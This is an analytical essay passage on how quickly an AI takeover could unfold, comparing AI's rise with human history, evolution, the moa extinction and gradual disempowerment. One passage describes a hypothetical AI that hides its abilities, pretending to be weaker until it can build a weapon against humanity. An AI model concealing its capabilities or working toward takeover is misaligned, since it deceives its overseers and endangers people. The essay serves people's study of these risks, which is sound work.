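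Better software can reach every robot within hours, but people still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, because current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

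On these assumptions, they consider making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Ten million robots working day and night could put in as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce.

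Those figures leave out robots that help build other robots, which would matter more as the number of robots grew. The number of humanoids would have to double about 16 times to go from 16,000 to a billion. At Forethought's rate of one doubling a year, that would take 16 years from the time robots could do the work, within the 10 to 20 years that Cotra's opponent expects. If the number doubled every six months, as production did up to 2025, it would take eight years.

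## How much human thinking AI would have to repeat

The amount of thinking involved limits how fast AI could retrace the human rise, as do experiments and factories. We can estimate the limit from thinking by adding up the years lived by everyone before industry, then dividing by the number of human years of thinking that AI systems could do in one year. The result is how many years AI would take to match that human effort if its only advantages were speed and numbers.

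### How many years people lived before 1750

To add up the person-years that humanity has lived, we need the population at each date, but nobody counted it for most of the past. Hanson starts from estimates by geneticists and anthropologists of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. These estimates and the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC fit a population that doubled about every 224,000 years. At that rate, there would have been about 1.6 million people when *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago.

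If a population doubles every D years and reaches P people after t years, its members have lived

P × (D/0.693) × (1 − 2^(−t/D))

person-years in that time. With P = 4 million, D = 224,000 and t = 288,000, this comes to about 0.76 trillion.

For later periods, Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, reproduce population figures from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation. They did this work for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. If the population grew steadily between each pair of dates, the sum is:

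| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Person-years lived (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago to 10,000 BC | 1.6 to 4 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 to 8,000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 BC to AD 1 | 5 to 300 | 0.58 |
| 1 to 1200 | 300 to 450 | 0.44 |
| 1200 to 1650 | 450 to 500 | 0.21 |
| 1650 to 1750 | 500 to 795 | 0.06 |
| Total | | about 2.1 |

Fabiano and Clare get a higher total, 2.76 trillion years of life from 190,000 BC to 1750, by multiplying the number of births by the average length of a life. But their method gives too many years for the farming period. Between AD 1 and 1200 they use 26.6 billion births and an average life of 28 years, which would require an average of 620 million people alive at once, but the population in the same data never exceeded 450 million. The Bureau's birth and population figures for those centuries fit together only if people lived about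 17 years on average.

Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) gives a lower figure of 1.65 trillion person-years from 50,000 BC to the present, half of them after 1309. If we leave out the years after 1750 and add Hanson's estimate for the years before 50,000 BC, the total is about 1.7 trillion.

The prehistoric part is the least certain. Because people today are genetically very similar, many geneticists infer that only about ten thousand of our ancestors were breeding at any one time during much of prehistory. The whole population would have been larger, but could still have been far smaller than Hanson's figures imply. If it was a tenth of what they imply, the first row of the table shrinks to 0.08 trillion. Adding the blog's lower figures for the farming period gives a total of about 1 trillion person-years, while adding Fabiano and Clare's farming figures to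 Hanson's prehistoric ones gives a little over 3 trillion. A reasonable estimate is therefore 2 trillion, with a range of 1 to 3 trillion.

### How much thinking one AI developer could do

In 2023, Steinhardt predicted that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2030 would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years at human speed.

He started with GPT-3. The computing used to train it could have produced about 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of thinking at 500 tokens a minute, his estimate of human speed. He expected training runs in 2030 to use about 33,000 times as much computing. Developers usually split extra computing between a larger model and more training data, so the computing needed for each token and the number of tokens a training run's computing could produce would both grow about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have been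 for the amount of computing used to train it. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 2.5 million years.

Steinhardt lowered the figure to 1.8 million because developers might run short of training text. His adjustment is rough, since the factors he lists multiply to about 1.4 million. But the difference is small compared with his uncertainty, as he saw only a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 400,000 and 10 million.

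These are years of nonstop thinking. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one AI year has as many hours as about 4.4 years of full-time human work.

Steinhardt wrote that the model could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, because each copy would run at five times human speed and finish a year's work in a fifth of a year. That would be 9 million years of thinking per year, and a developer would need about 39 million full-time employees to match it. Germany's labour force is about 44 million, and Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers in the world at about 30 million.

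Steinhardt expected parallel copies of an AI to do 2,500 years of learning a day. That is nearly three times the hours worked each day by Amazon's roughly 1.5 million employees, which add up to a little over 900 years.

### Whether 2.4 months is possible

The figure of 2.4 months doesn't fit the training time Steinhardt assumes. His 1.8 million years of work take as much computing as the training did. If the training took 1.2 years, the same computers would need another 1.2 years to do the work. Running each copy five times as fast doesn't shorten this, because a fast copy uses at least as much computing power as five slow ones.

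He took the limit of 1.2 years from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which explains why developers should limit how long they train a model. A developer who starts early has more time before a given deadline, but one who starts later can use better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, the best length for a run is 1/g years. Sevilla and colleagues estimated g as 0.822 (0.281 for chips plus 0.541 for methods), which gives about 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since raised its estimates of both rates, which shortens the best length to about 8.6 months.

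If the training run took 1.2 years, the developer's computers could do 1.5 million years of thinking per year, a sixth of the 9 million needed to finish in 2.4 months. If it took 8.6 months, they could do 2.5 million. To reach 9 million, the developer would have to complete the training in 2.4 months too, or obtain several times as many computers afterwards. Steinhardt thought a developer with a strong reason could increase the number of copies about tenfold, so 9 million is possible but generous.

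### Dividing one by the other

AI would need about 220,000 years to match the 2 trillion person-years that people lived before industry, if it did 9 million years of thinking per year. The range of 1 to 3 trillion person-years gives 110,000 to 330,000 years. If the developer used only the computers that trained the model, the AI would need about 1.3 million years. Matching their experience would take about 2.2 million years at 2,500 years of learning a day.

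This comparison is unfair to AI because people sleep and AI does not. If we count only 16 waking hours a day, the 220,000 years fall to about 150,000. If we count only 2,000 hours a year, the equivalent of a modern full-time job from birth for everyone who ever lived, they fall to about 50,000.

The result is so large because even 9 million tireless thinkers are few compared with humanity. If the population stays at 8 billion, people will live a total of 2 trillion person-years in about 250 years.

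The world already has far more AI capacity than Steinhardt expected one developer to have. If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, the output that Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's newest chips in May 2026 equals that of 60 million to 2.4 billion people thinking without a break. Those chips would still need 800 to 33,000 years to match all human life before 1750, even if they did nothing else. The longer time applies to long tasks, which are closer to real work.

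Continued growth could make this time much shorter. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the total would reach 2 trillion person-years in about six to nine years. But by then, capacity would have to be 1,000 to 40,000 times its 2026 level. Without better efficiency, even a thousandfold increase would take more electricity than the world now generates. More efficient chips and models would reduce the power needed, perhaps greatly, but there is no guarantee that growth would stay this fast for that long.

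Even with the speed and number of copies that Steinhardt forecast, AI could therefore not repeat the human past in a few years. To hold that AI would still be quick, defenders of the analogy need to argue either that it would not have to repeat most of what people did or that it would waste much less effort.

### Counting only the work of invention

People spent nearly all of the 2 trillion person-years on things other than making discoveries, such as sleeping, growing up, gathering food, ploughing fields and looking after children. An AI trying to advance technology would not have to do any of this, so the fairer comparison is with people who do research.

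The world had 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The figure comes from UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, and counts two half-time researchers as one. It implies a total of about 12 million researchers, and the number had been growing by 4.4% a year since 2015. In 2021, Science|Business reported an earlier UNESCO count of 8.8 million for 2018.

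At the generous rate, Steinhardt's AI workforce would do as many hours of work as 39 million full-time researchers, about three times the present number. Using only the computers that trained the model, it would do the work of about 6.6 million, roughly half the present number. If AI could do every part of research, one developer could match or exceed the rest of the world's scientists. The AI would still have to wait for experiments, and many of its copies might pursue the same ideas.

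We can apply the same correction to the past. The world now has about one full-time researcher for every 670 people. If people before 1750 had spent the same share of their time on invention, they would have done about 3 billion years of full-time inventive work, which AI equivalent to 39 million researchers could match in about 75 years. The true share is unknown. Hardly anyone was paid to do research, but a potter who tried a new clay or a farmer who saved the best seed was inventing too. AI would need between seven and eight years if the share was a tenth of today's, and about 750 years if it was ten times today's.

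Even 75 years would be slow for a takeoff, but this figure is based on AI repeating every failed attempt and every discovery that people made more than once, such as the separate inventions of farming. An AI trained on human writing can skip most of this work.

The human record also shows that people achieve much more when they can build on earlier results. By Fabiano and Clare's count, people lived about 0.9 trillion person-years between 1750 and 2020, only a third as many as in all the time before. In those years they developed almost all of modern medicine, engineering and physics. So a year of thinking does not produce a fixed amount of progress, and AI would not necessarily need as many years as people did.

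But existing knowledge gives AI no lead over people who also have it. To get ahead, AI would have to add to that knowledge faster than 12 million researchers can with their own AI systems. Whether it could do so depends on how much useful work each instance does, and hardly at all on the 2 trillion person-years.

### How many people one instance is worth

So far, one AI instance thinking at human speed has counted as one person. There is little reason to expect this to be right, because AI does some tasks far better than people and cannot do others at all.

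An AI instance may do much less work than a person, judging by the figures behind Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers. At Steinhardt's rate, a person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens an hour, but GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. On such tasks, an instance running at human speed therefore did the work of between 0.03 and 0.3 people. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, so an instance would do the work of more than one person on that task. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and later models can do much harder work.

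An AI could be worth many people if it made better choices about what to try. A researcher who picks the right experiment first does as much as ten who each pick a wrong one before finding it. The sums change as follows, if AI does 9 million years of thinking per year:

| Each instance is worth | Time to match all human life before 1750 | Time to match inventive work before 1750, at today's share | Size compared with today's researchers |
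|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a person | 2.2 million years | 750 years | A third |
| One person | 220,000 years | 75 years | 3 times |
| 10 people | 22,000 years | 7.5 years | 33 times |
| 100 people | 2,200 years | 9 months | 330 times |

If the model ran only on the computers that trained it, the workforce would be a sixth as large and every time in the table would be six times as long.

Even if each AI instance were worth 100 people, matching all of human life before industry would take more than 2,000 years. Finishing within a decade would require each instance to be worth more than 20,000 people. But if AI only has to match inventive work, instances worth ten people each could finish within a decade. The choice of what AI has to match changes the time needed about 3,000-fold, which is more than the 1,000-fold difference between valuing each instance at a tenth of a person and at 100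 people.

No single exchange rate between AI and human thinking can be right for every kind of work. A thousand average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician finds in a month, so an AI that solves such a problem is worth more than any number of them on that problem. But the same AI may save no time on a drug trial that takes a year to show whether the drug works.

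## Which part of human history is the right comparison

Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years. People then developed culture over hundreds of thousands of years, and well-equipped settlers later needed only a few centuries to wipe out species that had never encountered humans. How strongly this history suggests that an AI takeover would be slow depends on which of these processes the takeover would resemble.

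### The evolution of human brains

The longest of these periods is the one people most often cite as evidence that AI will rise quickly. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and human brains are now about four times as large. Seven million years is short compared with the roughly 500 million that animals had been evolving. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales all of animal evolution down to the length of AI research, which it dates from 1955. On that scale, AI would take about a year to go from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a human. The essay calls this comparison forced, and nothing connects the speed of evolution to the speed of research.

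Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues more carefully from the same history that improving the brain did not become drastically harder and remained useful. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous large step. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew instead.

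Humans, however, could never use what they learned to improve their own brains. Farming and science gave them more food and better machines, but not faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger, faster or better designed, a process called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky therefore expects AI to grow much faster than human civilisation did. If he is right, humans were slow partly because they could not improve themselves in this way.

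Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, a first improvement worth 1 unit leads to others worth 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If k is greater than 1, the improvements keep getting larger until something else stops them. The time between improvements matters too. A gain of 0.1% every hour, kept up for a year, multiplies ability about 6,300-fold. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its software before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

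He is very unsure how long this would take, and mentions times ranging from seconds to years. Nobody knows what k would be for an AI that improved itself without human help. Google found no significant acceleration in its AI research up to September 2026, which suggests that the effect was still weak while people did part of the work.

Christiano replied in 2018 that the jump from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to AI. Natural selection favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring, and a chimpanzee gains little from teaching others or inventing things its descendants might use. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology and culture, but for a long time selection did not favour those changes. Once it did, our ancestors improved quickly. AI developers always select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make a model ten times as useful, some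 company will probably make it soon. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales soar, but only because it had overlooked something so obvious for so long.

Christiano concludes that AI will become more useful fairly smoothly. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still sees about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

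Ngo doubts both parts of this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. Culture may be nearly useless to an animal until it can copy others accurately, and then become very useful. If so, humans jumped ahead because abilities depend on one another, and AI might make a similar jump no matter how carefully developers select for usefulness. Ngo gives this explanation a 40% chance of being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture, and Christiano's a 45% chance.

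Ngo gives only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks, now the basis of all leading AI models, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea until computing power is much cheaper, its eventual effect may be much larger. Even so, Ngo says writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

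The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that Christiano's argument requires only that people select for the right thing, not that they find improvements better than evolution does. Shah would expect smooth progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness. His example was a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of earlier training. Someone who measured only the physicist's algebra would see a sudden jump that someone measuring physics would not see.

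Ngo and Shah also disagreed about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting them to follow much the same path. The dispute is hard to settle from evolution alone because nobody can run this experiment.

Developers may not select for usefulness as directly as Christiano and Shah assume. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that developers have mostly used narrow substitutes, such as skill at a particular game. It concludes that evolution is weak evidence for sudden jumps, because evolution produced a jump even though it moves in small steps. A reader replied that evolution is little evidence either way, since it began selecting for intelligence late and then made fairly fast progress. The reader's view is more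 convincing, because the same record fits both accounts.

Both sides of this exchange also expect AI to move quickly by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, whereas a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts reports that Nick Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and Christiano's slow takeoff could be much shorter. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that, even if progress is continuous, there is about a 15% chance that AI goes from being able to automate 20% of economic tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than a year, and a 60% chance that this takes less than five.

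Human evolution is a worse guide to how fast AI could take over than to how fast its capabilities could grow. *Homo sapiens* had large brains for about 250,000 years before it had much measurable effect on the world's large animals, so better brains alone did not give it control over other species.

### The build-up of culture

Critics who expect a slow takeover have a better case if they compare AI's rise to the build-up of culture, which gave humans most of their power. Repeating all of that could take AI hundreds of thousands of years, even with millions of instances. But AI starts with what people have already written down, and some of the human delay came from an unstable climate that AI does not face.

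Some people use the same history to predict a sudden jump. They argue that evolution slowly produced brains that could learn, and human learning then advanced much faster than evolution. Training might likewise produce an AI that learns in its own way, much faster than training can improve it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects that animals lost what they had learned when they died, so humans gained enormously once culture let them keep it. Developers can already save what a model learns, so AI has no comparable loss to overcome.

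*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that Pope's account of evolution is misleading. Chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools from one another, so some of what animals learned outlived them long before humans existed. This weakens Pope's explanation of the human jump, but it does not show that AI will make a similar jump.

Yudkowsky considers a related objection, that humans gained their advantage by crossing a threshold that a species can cross only once. Chimpanzees accumulate very little knowledge and humans accumulate a great deal, so AI might not gain as much again by sharing knowledge better. He replies that humans may be only just over the threshold, because they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AIs could copy whole skills. Very large gains followed the printing press, even though it came long after speech and writing. He concedes that the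 first small step in sharing knowledge could still be worth more than all later ones. We can therefore infer little from the gap between humans and chimpanzees about how large the gap between AI and humans would be.

This comparison also leaves out the opponent's ability to copy advances. No other species could copy human culture, but people could learn from an AI's published discoveries. Improvements to its mind would be harder to copy because, as *How is this not a surface analogy?* points out, a person cannot install a better brain algorithm or faster neurons.

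### Equipped settlers and unprepared animals

The arrival of people in New Zealand is closer to a takeover, because one species displaced others. The settlers brought skills that their ancestors had developed elsewhere, and the moa were extinct within about two centuries. If AI's rise followed this pattern, the human history that AI learns from would be the long build-up, and the takeover itself could be short.

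The moa, though, had no chance to watch the settlers' abilities develop. People are building AI themselves and can test a model, delay it or abandon it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They also own the power stations and chip factories that AI would need at first, whereas the settlers did not need moa to maintain their canoes.

An AI could remove part of this advantage by hiding what it can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI with an IQ of 200 that needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. People would then see the AI coming but misjudge how close it was, so they would be better off than the moa but still not safe.

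Australia is a reason not to treat New Zealand as typical. Its large animals had never encountered humans either, yet their losses peaked roughly 13,500 years after people arrived. Even a well-equipped newcomer can take a long time to displace the existing inhabitants of a continent.

### Keeping the outcome but not the pace

Defenders of the analogy seem to use only the part that suits them, since they rely on how the human rise ended but say that its pace does not carry over to AI.

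People who argue about AI often accuse each other of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers an analogy with a different one. One person says AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and another says it will be fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky wants to reason about how AI works instead of trading analogies, but keeps returning to an analogy with chimpanzees. Critics are also selective if they use the human case to predict a slow rise but ignore how that rise ended for other animals.

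There is a reasonable defence, because the same cause can work at different rates in different cases. If yeast took eight hours to raise dough in a cold kitchen, a baker can expect it to raise dough in a warm one too, but in less time. The baker is justified in carrying over the result but not the time, because there is separate evidence that yeast works faster when it is warm.

Yudkowsky bases a similar argument on the work of the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a pattern in economic data may disappear when the conditions behind it change. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. That rate depended on how fast human engineers could work. An engineer who thought a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Factories and experiments would still cause delays, but it would be strange to expect the next doubling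 to take another 18 months.

Anyone using this defence has to show that greater ability caused human dominance, and that AI would have whatever else the cause required, such as a drive to gain control. They also need evidence from AI itself, because human history cannot show that AI escapes the limits that slowed humans or that the remaining delays are short. It is already well established that AI can be copied and can think fast, but there is much less evidence that these abilities speed up the whole process from research to control of the physical world.

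Hanson objects that people can easily invent hidden causes to support the forecast they prefer. He prefers to rely on patterns we can observe, and to test new theories on familiar cases first. This approach works well for ordinary plans. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail. Yudkowsky answers that this year's shopping closely resembles last year's, while AI differs greatly from anything in the past. He also admits that his own model gives only vague predictions, so his answer gives us more reason to distrust the old rate than to trust any particular new one.

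If differences between AI and humans can change the pace of a takeover, they can also change who ends up in control. Moa had no influence over the settlers' goals, but people choose how to train AI and may succeed in making it obedient.

### How fast the weaker side can respond

A takeover counts as fast here if it finishes before the weaker side can respond. Two centuries is a short time for a species that has to adapt by evolving. Yudkowsky cites a calculation that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If a generation lasted ten years, that would be nearly 8,000 years, and the moa had about 200. Animals can also learn to avoid hunters within a lifetime, but they cannot organise a defence or warn animals on other continents.

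People can recognise a threat, discuss it and act within months or years, so the critic no longer has to show that an AI takeover would last thousands of years. A takeover that lasted ten years might give people more opportunity to stop it than Australia's animals had to stop humans in 13,500 years.

Human dominance took a very long time but was still too fast for most of the largest animals, so the critic cannot use the dates to show that the losing side had time to respond. An AI takeover could likewise last much longer than a few days and still succeed, as long as it moved faster than people could agree on a response and carry it out. Agreement among rival companies and countries can take years.

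Suppose people notice the danger when AI has a tenth of the power it needs to take over, and its power doubles at a steady rate. It needs about 3.3 more doublings. If each takes four years, people have about 13 years to respond. If each takes a year, they have a little over three years, and if each takes a month, they have about 100 days. A society that needs two years to respond has enough time only if each doubling takes more than about seven months.

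People can respond to the danger only once they recognise it, which may be long after it begins. In the incidents of 2026, companies took from 15 minutes to several months to notice what their models had done. Regulation can also hide AI progress. Yudkowsky argues that governments may delay useful products such as self-driving cars, so AI could become dangerous before it has visibly changed most people's lives.

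A gradual takeoff would make warnings more likely. People could study AIs slightly less capable than the dangerous ones, and governments would have more reason to pay attention. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. This is plausible because during takeoff researchers would have much better evidence about the systems they needed to control.

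People invaded by other people have often lost even though they were able to respond. Spanish forces landed in Mexico in 1519 and captured the Aztec capital in 1521, helped by smallpox and the Aztecs' local enemies. But the Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the Spaniards' horses and remained largely independent until the nineteenth century. People facing a hostile AI might similarly use other AIs for defense, but only if they could trust those AIs.

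### Losing control gradually

AI could also gain control without seizing it. In 2019, Christiano described a future in which people give more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer reported crimes. In this future, the measures gradually diverge from what people want, and people become less and less able to change course.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any sudden leap in ability or any plan by AIs to take power. They think economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. When they wrote, workers had received about 60% of US output for over a century, and spending by consumers made up about 70% of it. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken these ties step by step:

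1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. People earn less and have less influence as consumers.
2. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and depend less on their citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now.
3. AI takes over more of the work of officials, police and soldiers, so strikes, protests and refusals to obey orders have less effect.
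4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

People might notice all this and still find it hard to stop, because a company or country that kept people in charge could lose to rivals that did not. Some remedies would also create new problems. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them.

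Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse them. People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance this time because many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals who can organise well. Countries may also take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

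Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept a loss of control passively. But resistance can fail, as it did when the machine-breakers tried to stop mechanisation. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but they had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. If AI could write scripts as well as they do, a strike would cost the studios much less. So Jedlička's main reason for hope, that people will resist, depends on the kind of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

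A slow takeover would not automatically be safe. People would have much more time to respond than in a sudden takeover, but as they waited they would lose some of the power they would have at the start of a sudden one. If they lost 5% of their remaining bargaining power each year, they would have about half of it after 14 years and a little over a third after 20. They might also stop learning skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse.

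Prosperity could make the loss of human influence hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues point out that output could grow rapidly, crime could fall and public services could improve while people had less and less say in how anything was run. They therefore want researchers to measure human influence directly. They also think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. A slow takeover would give people time to make one, but they would have to act while companies and governments still needed their cooperation.
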